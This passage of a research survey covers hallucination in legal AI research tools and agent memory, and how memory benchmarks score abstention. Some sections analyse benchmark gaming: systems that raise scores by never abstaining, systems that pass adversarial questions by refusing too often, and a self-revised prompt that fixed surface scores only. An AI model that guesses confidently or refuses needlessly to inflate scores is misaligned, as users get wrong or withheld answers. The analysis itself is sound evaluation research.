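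GPT-4 also did better on questions with false premises, answering 20 of 22 accurately, while Lexis+ AI and Westlaw answered 16 each. The graders accepted "I cannot find any information on this topic" as correct, so a tool whose search found nothing only had to say so. Two of the questions were about Luther A. Wilgarten, a fictional judge. GPT-4 and Westlaw handled both correctly, and Lexis+ AI hallucinated on both.

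In one exchange about Wilgarten's notable opinions, Lexis+ AI named a real case that another judge had decided. The search probably returned the case because the plaintiff, William Luther, had a name similar to the judge's. The model then used the case as evidence about Wilgarten.

Magesh and colleagues warn that these groups are too small for meaningful margins of error, but the pattern makes sense. Retrieval can help most when the model doesn't know the answer and the database contains it. When nothing in the database could answer the question, a search can supply material for a false answer that the model wouldn't otherwise have given.

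Better search would fix only some of the errors. The researchers compared the hallucinated responses with the documents each tool listed as its sources. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinations but only 20% of Westlaw's. Reasoning errors contributed to 61% of Westlaw's, often when the documents looked relevant. In one case, Westlaw's tool reported a defendant's announcement as the court's view. The researchers couldn't see which passages each tool had given its model, so they had to infer these causes.

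### The vendors' objections

The first version of the study, in May 2024, included Ask Practical Law AI but not Westlaw's research tool. Thomson Reuters objected that the researchers had used Practical Law for case-law research, which wasn't its purpose. The Stanford group replied that the company had refused several requests for access to the Westlaw tool (Artificial Lawyer, *Stanford GenAI Study Debacle*, 2024). LawNext's *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) fairly criticized the study for quoting an executive's claim that retrieval cuts hallucinations "to nearly zero" without explaining that he was talking about the Westlaw tool, which it hadn't tested.

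Thomson Reuters then gave the researchers access, and its preferred tool hallucinated on almost twice as many questions as Practical Law. The objection did help explain Practical Law's 128 incomplete responses, which reflect the limits of its database more than those of retrieval.

In a reply to the updated study, Thomson Reuters reported about 90% accuracy in its own tests. Two lawyers graded each answer to hundreds of real research questions, and a more senior lawyer settled disagreements. The company suggested that the study included types of question its customers rarely or never ask. Magesh and colleagues accept that their questions aren't a representative sample of what lawyers ask, which only the vendors know. They chose difficult questions to test whether retrieval had solved hallucination, as the marketing claimed.

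The published counts allow a rough check of the company's explanation. The least typical questions are probably those with false premises and those about simple case facts. Westlaw hallucinated on 56 of the other 150 questions, or 37%, which is higher than its overall rate. Thomson Reuters may have had other types of question in mind, but it didn't name them or include its own test questions in its reply.

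LexisNexis also reported a much lower rate in its own data and pointed to an upgrade released in late April 2024. Magesh and colleagues had finished testing Lexis+ AI by then and say their results don't cover the new version.

The two sides also disagreed about what a hallucination is. LexisNexis promised "hallucination-free linked legal citations", meaning that each link leads to a real document. Magesh and colleagues reply that, by that standard, a tool could link to *Brown v. Board of Education* on every question and never hallucinate. In *How Harmful Are Errors in AI Research Results?*, Dahn (2024) argues for the word "errors", because people often take "hallucination" to mean only a fabrication. Dahn heads product management for Westlaw, so he has an interest in the milder word, but a tool can misread a real judgment without inventing one. The study's rates combine confabulation with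 misread and outdated sources, so they can't show how much of each there was.

### Agents with memory and agents without it

Unlike a legal database, an agent's memory store may have no one responsible for removing outdated facts. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) tested in *TEPA* whether such facts can leave an agent worse off than if it had no memory.

In the main test, a simulated agent chooses a tool for each task, and the environment accepts only one. The agent can save which tool worked for which kind of task. The accepted tool changes without notice partway through the run and later changes back. Each run has four phases of 40 tasks: a stable phase, a phase of slight change, a full reversal and a return. The researchers repeated the run 50 times. They then repeated the experiment with software that opens real data files, and ran another in which a user's preferences change. The table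 shows the percentage of tasks completed successfully during the reversal.

| Test | No memory | Store that keeps every record | TEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated tools | 30.9 | 21.0 | 95.0 |
| Real data files | 29.8 | 20.3 | 95.0 |
| User preferences | 83.7 | 13.8 | 87.2 |

The store that kept every record did worse than no memory in all three tests. But these figures don't measure confabulation, because the tests used deterministic programs instead of a language model, and an agent that picked the old tool was following a stored record. The results show that an outdated record can do more harm than a missing one if the agent trusts it.

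Memory was useful while the old tool still worked. TEPA led the store that kept everything by 74.0 percentage points during the reversal but by only 16.7 over the whole run, so that store must have led TEPA by about two points on average in the other three phases.

TEPA gives each record a key, such as the type of task, and a value, such as the tool that worked. It counts the later results that support the record (s) and those that contradict it (f), and estimates how likely the record is to be valid:

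q = (s + 1) / (s + f + 2)

The software revokes a record if q falls below 0.3 after at least five results. A revoked record stays in an archive, where a developer can inspect it, but an ordinary search no longer returns it. This rule alone would be slow, because a tool that had worked eight times would have q = 0.9 and need 21 contradictions to fall below 0.3. So the software also revokes a record when its recent success rate drops below 34%, provided there are at least three results. The 95% success rate means the agent failed about two of the 40 tasks after the change, mostly before it had enough evidence to drop the old tool.

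Removing outdated records can't be the only reason for TEPA's lead. Zhou and colleagues also tested a version that was given the exact time of the tool change in advance and reset its memory then. It removed the old records sooner than TEPA did but completed fewer tasks than TEPA, at 81.2%. TEPA must also have been better at learning or using the new records.

A simpler store, which overwrites an old value with the latest one, scored 21.0% on the simulated tools, no better than keeping everything. This was because the test had it save only successful attempts, so the old tool stayed on record until another one worked. When the new facts arrived as plain statements, overwriting and TEPA both answered 89.0% of the questions correctly, compared with 58.3% for the store that kept everything.

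That comparison did use a language model, DeepSeek-v4-Flash, but it didn't include a run without memory. It therefore shows that replacing old facts helps, but not whether a language model with outdated memories does worse than one with none. Replacing facts did worse than keeping everything on a much longer version of the test, where TEPA answered no questions correctly and the store that kept everything got 35% right.

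In the preference test, the agent without memory did well, presumably because it could use the feedback the user had just given. The best version of TEPA, which tries out a new record before relying on it, avoided the damage from outdated preferences. But over the whole run it led the agent without memory by only 0.2 percentage points, well within the margin of error.

### Answers made up from retrieved records

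Studying confabulation directly requires comparing an agent's answers with its records. *MemGuard* (2026) includes labels for this comparison, for cases where the original conversation doesn't contain the answer. "False positive retrieval" means the records are on the right topic but don't contain the answer. In the paper's example, a model is asked for the user's blood type, reads that the user exercises regularly and had a check-up last year, and answers O+. "Context overextension" means the records contain weak or partial evidence and the model invents the rest.

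Both labels treat the retrieved records as the cause of the invented answer. This is plausible, but the same model might have guessed a blood type without any records. Only a run on the same question without retrieval could show whether the records made the difference. GPT-4's correct answers about Judge Wilgarten provided that comparison for the legal tools.

A model can also confabulate after a successful search. Rajeshkanna and Sivadhanushya, in *Conversational Hallucination Drift*, sort memory errors into commission, omission, distortion and confabulation. They tested Qwen3-32B with a retrieval system on LongMemEval, and three annotators labelled the results with close agreement. In the omissions, the model reported that retrieval had failed. The confabulations occurred even when the correct answer was in the context. Rajeshkanna and Sivadhanushya conclude that better retrieval can reduce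 omissions but won't remove confabulation.

Their system, however, answered only 24.9% of the questions correctly, while the simplified memory systems that Li and colleagues tested on the same benchmark got about 70% right. In Yuan and colleagues' experiments, GPT-5-mini seldom answered wrongly when it had a relevant record. A stronger model may therefore make far fewer errors of this kind, though these results give no reason to expect that it would make none.

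### When retrieval does more good than harm

Zhou and colleagues give a condition under which a store that keeps everything is worse than no memory:

ξ · η > b

Here ξ is the chance that a search returns an outdated record, η is the chance that the agent follows it, and b is the benefit of the records that are still correct. Suppose 40% of searches return an outdated record and the agent follows it half the time. Memory then causes 20 errors in every 100 questions, so it has to prevent more than 20 others to reduce errors overall.

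The same reasoning applies to irrelevant records if ξ is the chance of retrieving one and η is the chance that the model bases its answer on it. In the legal study, b was large for recent changes in the law, where GPT-4 was usually wrong, and small for well-established rules, where it was usually right. For personal facts, b can be even larger because a model without memory has no access to them. But such a model is also unlikely to answer as if it did, so its errors are mostly omissions. Retrieval then turns many omissions into correct answers and some into confabulations.

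Zhou and colleagues built their simulated agents to act on their records, which kept η high. A language model can instead decline to answer when a record is irrelevant, as many did after one search in Thakur and colleagues' tests. Retrieval therefore reduced false answers when the model declined to answer after a poor result, and increased them when the model used whatever the search returned.

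## How memory benchmarks score "I don't know"

Developers most often compare memory systems on two benchmarks, LoCoMo and LongMemEval. Both include questions that the conversations don't answer, so both could show how often a system makes something up when there is nothing to recall. Published scores seldom show this, because many papers leave these questions out or score them together with the rest.

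### LoCoMo's adversarial questions

Language models wrote the conversations in LoCoMo. For *Evaluating Very Long-Term Conversational Memory of LLM Agents*, Maharana, Lee and colleagues (2024) paired up agents and gave each one a persona and a timeline of causally linked life events. The agents chatted over as many as 32 sessions, sometimes sharing images. According to the project page, each agent had its own memory to keep its story consistent, and human annotators filtered and corrected the conversations. A conversation averages 600 turns and about 16,000 tokens.

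The version that most of the papers below use has ten conversations. *LycheeMemory V2* (2026) counts 1,986 questions in it, and *AMA* (2026) lists the sizes of four of the five types:

- 841 single-hop questions, which need one fact from the conversation
- 282 multi-hop questions, which combine several facts
- 321 temporal questions, about dates and order
- 96 open-domain questions, which also need general knowledge

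These add up to 1,540. The other 446, or 22.5%, are adversarial questions, which seem answerable from the conversation but aren't. Suppose two friends, Tom and Anna, talk about how Priya hurt her knee. An adversarial question could ask how Tom hurt his knee. A search will probably return the passage about Priya, and a model that doesn't check whose injury it describes will answer from it. The right response is that the conversation has no information about this.

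Terranova and colleagues follow Maharana and colleagues in scoring unanswerable questions by a fixed phrase. An answer gets 1 if it contains "no information available" and 0 otherwise, so the reply "Tom never mentions a knee injury" gets 0, though their prompt tells the model which phrase to use.

Earlier studies, including the original LoCoMo paper and the A-MEM paper, changed the prompt to suit the type of question and turned adversarial questions into multiple choice. This makes the test easier than real use, where no label warns that a question may have no answer. Terranova and colleagues used the same prompt for every type, and one result reversed. Xu and colleagues had found that GPT-4o mini did better on adversarial questions with the whole conversation (69.2) than with A-MEM (50.0). With the single prompt, the model scored 52.9 with the whole conversation and 64.9 with A-MEM. The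 prompt may not be the only reason, because Terranova and colleagues also retrieved 10 notes instead of 40.

### Leaving the adversarial questions out

Many papers report only the other 1,540 questions. *AMA* and *LycheeMemory V2* do, as does the comparison of writing and search methods by Yuan and colleagues. *RL-Guided Temporal Localization for Dual-Channel Retrieval in Long-Horizon Agent Memory* (2026) drops the adversarial questions "following prior work". *LycheeMemory V2* correctly notes that they aren't part of the standard setting, but that is partly because so many papers have left them out.

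*Memory is Reconstructed, Not Retrieved* (2026), the paper behind MRAgent, gives better reasons for leaving out adversarial questions. Most of the systems it compares don't support them, and they mainly test whether a model can spot an unanswerable query, which is a different skill from piecing a memory together. Leaving them out is fair in a comparison of search methods, since no search can find a record that doesn't exist, but it is less fair when a developer presents the result as the accuracy of a whole memory system, whose users will sometimes ask about things they never mentioned.

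Leaving out the adversarial questions could easily change a ranking. *Recall What Is Missing* (Feng and Fan, 2026) describes MemPursuit, a method for choosing which retrieved records to pass to the answering model. It starts with the record closest to the question, then favours records that cover the part of the question the chosen ones don't. With GPT-4o mini as the answering model, MemPursuit got 1,341 of the 1,540 non-adversarial questions right (87.1%), and MemOS got 1,301 (84.5%). On all 1,986 questions, MemPursuit's score could be anywhere from 67.5%, if it failed every adversarial question, to 90.0%, if it passed them all. MemOS would overtake it by getting 41 more of the 446 adversarial questions right than MemPursuit.

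### LongMemEval's 30 abstention questions

*LongMemEval* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) lists abstention among the five memory abilities a chat assistant needs, along with extracting facts, combining information across sessions, reasoning about time and keeping up with changes. Human experts wrote or rewrote all 500 questions from a model's drafts. For each question, a model playing the user mentions the relevant facts in passing, for example by asking about car insurance instead of announcing a new car. The researchers place these sessions among unrelated ones to make a history of about 115,000 tokens, or 1.5 million in the longer version.

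Wu, Wang and colleagues made the abstention questions by adding a false premise to each of 30 questions of the other types. For example, the question about how long the remote shutter release took to arrive could become a question about a camera bag that the user never ordered. The assistant should reply that it doesn't know. Because they assembled each history themselves, Wu, Wang and colleagues can be fairly sure that the fact is missing.

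GPT-4o judges the answers, using a different prompt for each type of problem, and the researchers report that it agreed with human experts more than 97% of the time. That is good for a total score, but if GPT-4o misjudged 3% of 500 answers, that would be 15 errors, and there are only 30 abstention questions.

Thirty questions are also too few for a precise score. If a system handles 20 of them correctly, its abstention score is 67%, with a margin of error of about 17 percentage points.

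Published results often don't include a separate score for abstention. Feng and Fan report that MemPursuit got 71.2% on LongMemEval with GPT-4o mini and 75.0% with Qwen3-30B, the highest totals in their comparison. They also give scores for six types of question, but abstention isn't one of them. The percentages fit group sizes that add up to 500, so the abstention questions must be mixed in with the other types. With GPT-4o mini, MemPursuit answered 356 questions correctly. If it passed all 30 abstention questions, it got 69.4% of the answerable ones right, and if it failed all 30, it got 75.7%. The total is the same in both cases, although a system that passed all 30 would be much safer to rely on.

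A system that never abstains fails all 30 abstention questions of the 500, so it loses 6 percentage points and can still score up to 94%. It could lose 22.5 points on the full LoCoMo set, but it loses nothing on the 1,540 questions usually used.

### What a guess is worth

Suppose a model has an answer with probability p of being right. Under right-or-wrong marking, a correct answer scores 1, while a wrong answer and an abstention both score 0. For a question that has an answer, the expected score from answering is

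p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

On an answerable question, a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than an abstention, and a guess with no chance has the same score. Unanswerable questions change this a little, because abstaining on them earns the point. If the model assigns probability u to a question being unanswerable, abstaining has an expected score of u, so guessing has a higher expected score whenever p, the probability that the guess is right, is greater than u. About 6% of LongMemEval's questions are unanswerable, so a model with no other information about a question would have a higher expected score from an answer with a one-in-ten chance of being right than from "I don't know".

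Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (September 2025) that this kind of scoring rewards models for guessing. They propose telling the model a confidence threshold t and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, while still giving an abstention 0.

The size of the penalty follows from the threshold. If a wrong answer costs c points, the expected score from answering is p − (1 − p)c. This is above 0 when p is greater than c/(1 + c). Substituting c = t/(1 − t) gives

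c/(1 + c) = [t/(1 − t)] / [1/(1 − t)] = t

Answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only when the model's confidence is above the threshold t. A threshold of 0.5 means a penalty of 1 point for a wrong answer, 0.75 means 3 points, and 0.9 means 9 points. With a penalty of 3, a model with 90% confidence about why the user called off the hike has an expected score of 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 points if it answers. If it has a 20% chance of guessing what the dentist said, its expected score for answering is 0.2 − 0.8 × 3 = −2.2, so it should abstain.

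This example compares three invented systems on LongMemEval's 470 answerable and 30 unanswerable questions. As in the benchmark, a system earns a point for abstaining on an unanswerable question.

| | Always answers | Abstains when unsure | Always abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable: right | 360 | 330 | 0 |
| Answerable: wrong | 110 | 20 | 0 |
| Answerable: abstained | 0 | 120 | 470 |
| Unanswerable: abstained | 0 | 30 | 30 |
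| Unanswerable: wrong | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Right-or-wrong score | 72% | 72% | 6% |
| Score with a penalty of 1 | 44% | 68% | 6% |
| Score with a penalty of 3 | −12% | 60% | 6% |

The first system guesses on the 120 answerable questions that the second leaves unanswered and gets 30 right, which exactly offsets the 30 unanswerable questions it fails. So a developer whose system guesses correctly slightly more than one time in four would raise its LongMemEval score by telling it never to abstain, although the system would then give 140 wrong answers instead of 20.

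The penalty rule helps only if the model can estimate its own confidence reasonably well, and a lucky guess about someone's past still earns a full point.

### A prompt that forbids "no record"

The prompt that Feng and Fan used for LoCoMo in October 2026 shows what this incentive can lead to. They took it from Mem0's code and gave the same prompt to every system they compared, so it didn't favour their own method. It takes the answering model through seven steps. The last one tells the model to commit to an answer. Whenever at least one memory is relevant to the question, the model has to give its best answer without hedging, and the prompt bans replies such as "no record" or "not mentioned". An earlier step reads, "The question assumes something happened. Find WHAT happened, don't say nothing happened."

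To prevent confabulation, the same prompt also forbids the model from giving names, titles, places or dates that don't appear in any memory. The only exception is when a memory describes something recognizable, such as the plot of a well-known film, which the model may then name. If the detail asked for is missing, the model should report what the memories do contain instead of guessing. Another step is to check that each memory is about the right person.

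These instructions are sensible for the 1,540 questions, because every one has an answer and a reply of "no record" is always wrong. MemGPT's developers gave their model a similar assurance. Yuan and colleagues used a milder prompt that let the model admit a gap before trying to answer anyway.

The grading instructions also encourage answering, because they tell the judge to be generous and accept an answer that touches on the same topic as the reference answer. A reply that names several possibilities, or gives a related fact instead of the requested one, may therefore pass. For list questions, the prompt tells the model to include more items rather than fewer when there is some evidence for them.

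Suppose a user asks this system, "How did I hurt my knee?", when the user's knee is fine and the store records only that Priya hurt hers. The rule about the right person should stop the model from attributing Priya's injury to the user, and the ban on invented details should stop it from making up a fall. The model also can't say that no injury happened, which is reasonable because the store doesn't prove that. But if the model counts the record about Priya as relevant, it can't say that it has no record of the user's injury, even though that is the only reply that would be both accurate and useful.

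Under the prompt's rules, the agent can only answer with something like "Priya hurt her knee, and you called off Saturday's hike." This is true, and an attentive user might infer that the agent knows of no other injury. But a model told to be direct and avoid caveats may well relax one of the other rules and reply that the user hurt their knee on the hike.

The ban on "no record" wouldn't apply if none of the retrieved records were relevant. But Feng and Fan's main setup gave the model 50 records per question, and among 50 records about one person's life, at least one will usually look related. The experiment left out LoCoMo's adversarial questions, which would have tested how the model resolves the conflict. Feng and Fan also used Mem0's prompts for LongMemEval, but didn't report results for the abstention questions separately.

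### Passing by refusing

An agent also fails if it says "no record" too often. If a user asks which antibiotic their sister can't take and the agent overlooks the record of her penicillin allergy, answering "I have no record of an allergy" could harm her.

Terranova and colleagues' results show how a system can score well on adversarial questions by refusing to answer. The table gives averages over five runs for some of their systems. The first four columns are F1 scores, and the last is the percentage of adversarial questions on which the model gave the required phrase.

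| Model and memory | Single-hop | Multi-hop | Temporal | Open-domain | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, embedding search | 6.5 | 8.2 | 5.0 | 5.7 | 14.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, A-MEM | 2.1 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 2.5 | 65.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, embedding search | 21.1 | 8.3 | 4.9 | 13.9 | 95.3 |
| GPT-4o mini, embedding search | 30.0 | 31.8 | 11.6 | 49.4 | 84.3 |
| GPT-4o mini, search and rewritten prompt | 15.6 | 13.2 | 6.5 | 22.8 | 93.1 |
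| GPT-4o mini, search and past examples | 32.2 | 40.7 | 12.2 | 51.9 | 77.6 |

Qwen with embedding search has the best adversarial score in the table but single-digit scores on multi-hop and temporal questions. Terranova and colleagues note that weaker models with memory can answer "no information available" too often. The total is more clearly misleading for Llama with A-MEM. It scored lower than Llama with embedding search on all four kinds of answerable question, but its simple average over the five columns is higher, at 15.1 compared with 7.9, entirely because of the adversarial questions.

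The rows for GPT-4o mini show the same trade-off within one model. To produce the rewritten prompt, Terranova and colleagues had the model answer the questions about one conversation, compare its answers with the correct ones and revise its own instructions. The new instructions raised the adversarial score by 9 points and cut the multi-hop score by more than half. The researchers found that the revisions fixed surface problems, such as poor performance on adversarial questions, without producing a better general strategy.

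For the last row, the model wrote a short reflection on each of its earlier answers, and the software added the three most similar examples to each new prompt. This moved GPT-4o mini's scores the other way, with more correct answers and fewer correct refusals. The researchers conclude that such examples can help models recognize the limits of their knowledge. GPT-4o mini's drop in correct refusals doesn't fit that conclusion, but the results for Llama 3.2 3B do, as its adversarial score rose from 14.3 to 71.8 while its single-hop score rose from 6.5 to 19.4.

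### Tests that count both errors

A test can guard against both failures by including plenty of answerable and unanswerable questions and reporting the scores separately, as *DeclineCraft* does. When Thakur and colleagues let the models search again, accuracy on the answerable questions rose by less than a point, while correct abstention fell by 10 points. A benchmark without the unanswerable questions would have shown a small improvement, but the share of all 1,000 questions that the models handled correctly fell from 64.9% to 62.4%.

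HaluMem also reports wrong answers and omissions separately, and about 24% of its questions have no answer in the conversations. Chen, Niu and colleagues didn't deduct points for wrong answers, but Kalai and colleagues' rule is easy to apply to their published percentages. The last row shows a hypothetical system that abstains on every question.

| System | Correct answers | Score with a penalty of 1 | Score with a penalty of 3 |
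|---|---|---|---|
| MemOS | 67.2 | 52.0 | 21.6 |
| Zep | 55.5 | 33.6 | −10.2 |
| Mem0, graph version | 54.7 | 35.4 | −3.2 |
| Supermemory | 54.1 | 31.9 | −12.5 |
| Mem0 | 53.0 | 33.8 | −4.6 |
| Memobase | 35.3 | 5.3 | −54.7 |
| Always abstains | 23.9 | 23.9 | 23.9 |

Zep ranks second by correct answers, but with a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, both versions of Mem0 pass it because they gave fewer wrong answers, though the plain version does so only narrowly. With a penalty of 3, all six systems score below a system that always abstains. They may still be useful, since GPT-4o wrote the answers without knowing about any penalty and would presumably have abstained more often if the prompt had set a confidence threshold of 75%.

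The last row also shows a gap in the penalty rule. An abstention on an answerable question scores 0 however much the forgotten fact matters to the user, whether it is a restaurant or an allergy. A memory benchmark could deduct points for such abstentions, since its designers know which facts were in the conversation. The size of the deduction, like the penalty for a wrong answer, would depend on what the agent is for.

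## When finding nothing justifies saying no

An agent that finds no record of a dentist appointment can report that it found none, but it needs more evidence to tell the user, "You didn't have a dentist appointment." A receptionist at the dental practice could say that after checking the appointment book, because the staff enter every appointment in it. An agent's memory store rarely covers any part of a user's life that thoroughly.

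### Closed and open worlds

*Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* (Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues, 2023) compares the two standard ways database researchers interpret a missing fact. The closed-world assumption treats any statement that isn't in the database as false, while the open-world assumption treats its truth as unknown.

Their example is a short database entry on Marie Curie that lists Poland as her only country of citizenship. If someone asks whether she was an Australian citizen, the answer is "no" under the closed-world assumption and "unknown" under the open-world one. Here "no" is correct, but the entry also omits her Russian and French citizenships and her Nobel Prize in Chemistry, so the closed-world assumption would give the wrong answer about those.

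The closed-world assumption works for a university's list of students, because nobody becomes a student without signing up. Most databases built from the web use the open-world assumption, because they couldn't list every American, for example. Taken strictly, however, the open-world assumption means that a database holding only positive facts can never justify the answer "no".

A completeness statement allows "no" within a stated scope. Let K be the actual database and Kⁱ an ideal one that contains every true statement on the subject. A selection condition σ picks out some of the statements, such as all the winners of the Nobel Prize in Physics. Razniewski and colleagues define completeness and recall for that selection as follows:

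K is complete for σ if σ(K) = σ(Kⁱ)

recall = |σ(K)| / |σ(Kⁱ)|

The vertical bars count statements. A database with 200 of the 218 physics prize winners has a recall of 92%, so it isn't complete. Once it has all 218, Stephen Hawking's absence from it shows that he didn't win the physics prize, but not whether he won some other award.

Nobody has the ideal database, so the evidence for completeness has to come from somewhere else. For example, a text might mention that 218 people have won the prize, and a developer could compare that figure with the number of winners in the database. Such figures seldom exist for a user's life. Some subjects don't even have a definite full list. Albert Einstein played the violin, but Razniewski and colleagues point out that it's unclear whether going for walks or eating chocolate should count among his hobbies.

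A memory store can still be complete within a narrow scope. MemGPT saves every message word for word, so its developer could truthfully state that the store holds everything the user has written since, say, 1 March. If a search that would catch any mention of a dentist found none, the agent could say, "You haven't mentioned a dentist to me since 1 March." It couldn't say that the user hadn't been to one. A store of extracted facts doesn't support even the first claim, because the write step may have dropped a mention of a dentist.

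The agent can answer "no" from an incomplete store if the user has stated the negative fact directly. A record that reads "The user has no drug allergies" is enough, provided it's still current. Razniewski and colleagues note that true negative statements are practically endless, so a database can include only a few, selected for importance. In a conversation, the user does some of that selecting by choosing what to mention.

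### How far an empty result lowers the probability

Completeness is all or nothing, but most memory stores hold some of the relevant facts and miss others. An empty result from such a store is still evidence, and Bayes' rule gives its strength. Let p be the probability, before the search, that an event occurred. Let r be the chance that the search would return a record of the event if it had occurred, which is write recall multiplied by retrieval recall. After an empty result, the probability that the event occurred is

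p(1 − r) / (p(1 − r) + 1 − p)

The numerator is the chance that the event occurred and the search missed it. The denominator is that chance plus the chance that the event never occurred. The formula assumes that a search never returns a record of something that didn't happen.

In the HaluMem tests, Mem0 saved 42.9% of the facts it should have. Assuming its searches find 80% of what it saved, r is 0.429 × 0.8, or 0.343. If half of 200 users have told the agent about a dentist appointment, p is 0.5. The search finds a record for about 34 of those 100 users and misses 66. It also returns nothing for the 100 who never mentioned an appointment. So about 66 of the 166 users with an empty result did mention one, and an empty result lowers the probability that a user mentioned an appointment only from 0.50 to about 0.40. With r at 0.99, the probability would fall to about 0.01.

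This table gives the probability after an empty result for three starting values. The middle row uses MemOS's write recall of 74.1%, again with an assumed retrieval recall of 80%.

| Chance that the search would find it (r) | Starting at 0.05 | Starting at 0.50 | Starting at 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.34 (Mem0) | 0.03 | 0.40 | 0.86 |
| 0.59 (MemOS) | 0.02 | 0.29 | 0.79 |
| 0.99 | under 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.08 |

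If an event is unlikely, "no" is probably right even when the store is missing many records, but mainly because the event was unlikely before the search. Finding nothing about a very likely event leaves some doubt even when the store is nearly complete. How low the probability must be before an agent says "no" depends on how much harm a mistake would do.

Better searching can't make up for a weak write step, because no search can find a fact that was never saved. Even if Mem0's search found every saved fact, the probability in the example would still be 0.36. For the same reason, an agent that searches again in different words shouldn't apply the formula a second time as though the new result were independent. That would lower the estimate to 0.30, which is below what even a perfect search could justify.

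The value of r also depends on the question. HaluMem's write recall covers only facts that came up in conversation, so the 0.40 is the probability that the user mentioned an appointment. For the probability that the appointment happened, r must also include the chance that the user would have mentioned it. If that chance is one half, r falls to 0.17 and the probability that the appointment happened is 0.45 after an empty result, which makes the empty result very weak evidence against it.

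An average can also hide large differences between facts. Mem0 saved important facts more reliably than trivial ones, so finding no record of an operation is better evidence that it didn't happen than finding no record of a lunch. Unreported search errors weaken the evidence further. If r is 0.99 when the search works, but one search in twenty fails and returns an empty list, the probability in the example is about 0.06 rather than 0.01.

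Embedding search nearly always returns something, so an "empty result" in the formula means that the answering model has read the weak matches and judged none of them relevant to the question. Wrongly dismissing a relevant record lowers r just as a failed search would.

### The same facts with different coverage

An agent seldom knows p or r, so the model has to judge from the text whether the evidence covers the question. Min, Edemacu and colleagues (2026), in *When Absence Is Evidence*, test this with a benchmark called CROWN-QA. Each question asks about something that doesn't appear in the evidence, and the model has to choose between the labels "certified negative" and "unknown". "Certified negative" is correct only if the evidence is complete for some scope that contains the question's whole scope.

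One question is whether MLConf 2025, an invented conference, published a paper with "structured prompt plans" in its title. The evidence lists three titles, none with that phrase. The question has two versions, which differ only in where the list comes from. In one, it comes from the "master index" of the proceedings, so the answer is no. In the other, it comes from the "highlights digest", so the answer is unknown.

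The main part of the benchmark has 2,500 such pairs, built from invented student records, grant rules, lists of drug contraindications, legal rules and catalogues. In half of them, the second version is incomplete. In the other half, it is complete only for a different scope, such as the conference's main track when the question asks about all tracks. A model that always answers "no" gets half the answers right, and so does one that always answers "unknown".

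Min and colleagues call it over-closure when a model outputs "no" although the evidence doesn't cover the question. The opposite error is needless abstention, when the model outputs "unknown" although the evidence does cover the question. Each cell of this table gives the over-closure rate first and the needless abstention rate second, both in percent.

| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemma-4-12B |
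|---|---|---|---|
| No explicit rules | 37.2 / 21.6 | 40.8 / 11.8 | 76.0 / 0.9 |
| Rules for each label | 26.9 / 13.2 | 13.3 / 19.6 | 44.6 / 5.4 |
| Rules, and "unknown" when in doubt | 13.0 / 30.6 | 12.1 / 21.7 | 31.0 / 6.8 |
| Rules, then a second check | 8.8 / 42.3 | 16.6 / 13.1 | 51.8 / 2.0 |
| Rules and step-by-step reasoning | 27.9 / 4.4 | 12.4 / 7.8 | 24.8 / 4.9 |

When the prompt contained no rules, all three models over-closed more often than they abstained needlessly. That prompt didn't explain the labels, so some of the errors may come from confusion about what "certified negative" meant. Adding the rules reduced over-closure in all three models, and by two thirds in Haiku.

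Telling Qwen to choose "unknown" when in doubt cut its over-closure from 26.9% to 13.0%, but its needless abstention rose from 13.2% to 30.6%. Since the two kinds of question are equally common, its total error rate went up slightly, from about 20% to 22%. The instruction made Qwen more cautious but no better at distinguishing the two kinds of evidence.

Min and colleagues conclude that prompting moves errors from one kind to the other instead of consistently removing them. That is true of the instruction to Qwen, but it somewhat understates the benefit of step-by-step reasoning, which raised overall accuracy in all three models. Gemma's over-closure fell by almost 20 points with no increase in needless abstention.

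### Sources that are incomplete by implication

The models failed almost completely on one kind of evidence, which the average scores obscure. Min and colleagues expressed coverage in four ways. Some evidence is explicitly labelled complete or partial, and some is described with a paraphrase such as "the official registry". In a third group, only the type of source indicates coverage, as with the master index and the highlights digest. The fourth group prominently mentions a complete source but doesn't establish that the displayed list covers the question. This table shows how often each model got both versions of a pair right when the second version was incomplete. The models had the rules and reasoned step by step.

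| Model | Stated openly | Paraphrased | Implied by the source | Misleading mention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 94.9% | 97.1% | 8.7% | 33.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100.0% | 99.4% | 15.1% | 75.6% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 99.4% | 99.4% | 6.4% | 61.5% |

So the models could apply the rule almost perfectly when the evidence included a statement of what it covered. When they had to infer that a source was incomplete, they usually answered no. Qwen answered 16.0% of the implicitly incomplete versions correctly, Haiku 22.1% and Gemma 6.7%. The sources in these versions were an "activity feed", an "update bulletin", a "highlights digest" and a "briefing summary", and the models did badly on all four.

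The models were right more than 90% of the time on the matching complete versions. Min and colleagues take this to mean that models often recognize implicitly complete evidence, but a model that treats every named source as complete would get the same result. Without step-by-step reasoning, Gemma labelled every version "certified negative", whether complete or incomplete, so it scored 100% on the complete versions and zero on the incomplete ones.

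In another condition, the model had to write down the scope of the question and the coverage of the evidence before deciding whether the coverage included the scope. When the decision was wrong, a script looked for the first field with a mistake. This was most often the description of the evidence, in 45% of Haiku's errors, 50% of Qwen's and 72% of Gemma's. The models therefore often misjudged what the source covered before comparing it with the question.

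Min and colleagues repeated the test with real documents, using 266 questions about conference papers. The evidence was either the full title lists of both collections in the question, the full list of only one, or some of the titles from both. With rules and reasoning, Haiku answered every question correctly when given both full lists, 98.1% when given one full list and 27.8% when given partial lists. With partial lists, Gemma answered 3.4% correctly and Qwen 66.5%.

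For drug labels, the incomplete evidence was the "Highlights" section, which states that it doesn't include all the information needed to use the drug. With the same prompt, Haiku was right on 85.0% of these cases, Qwen on 97.4% and Gemma on 100%. Labels and title lists differ in other ways, but this fits the synthetic result, where the models did well when the evidence stated its limits.

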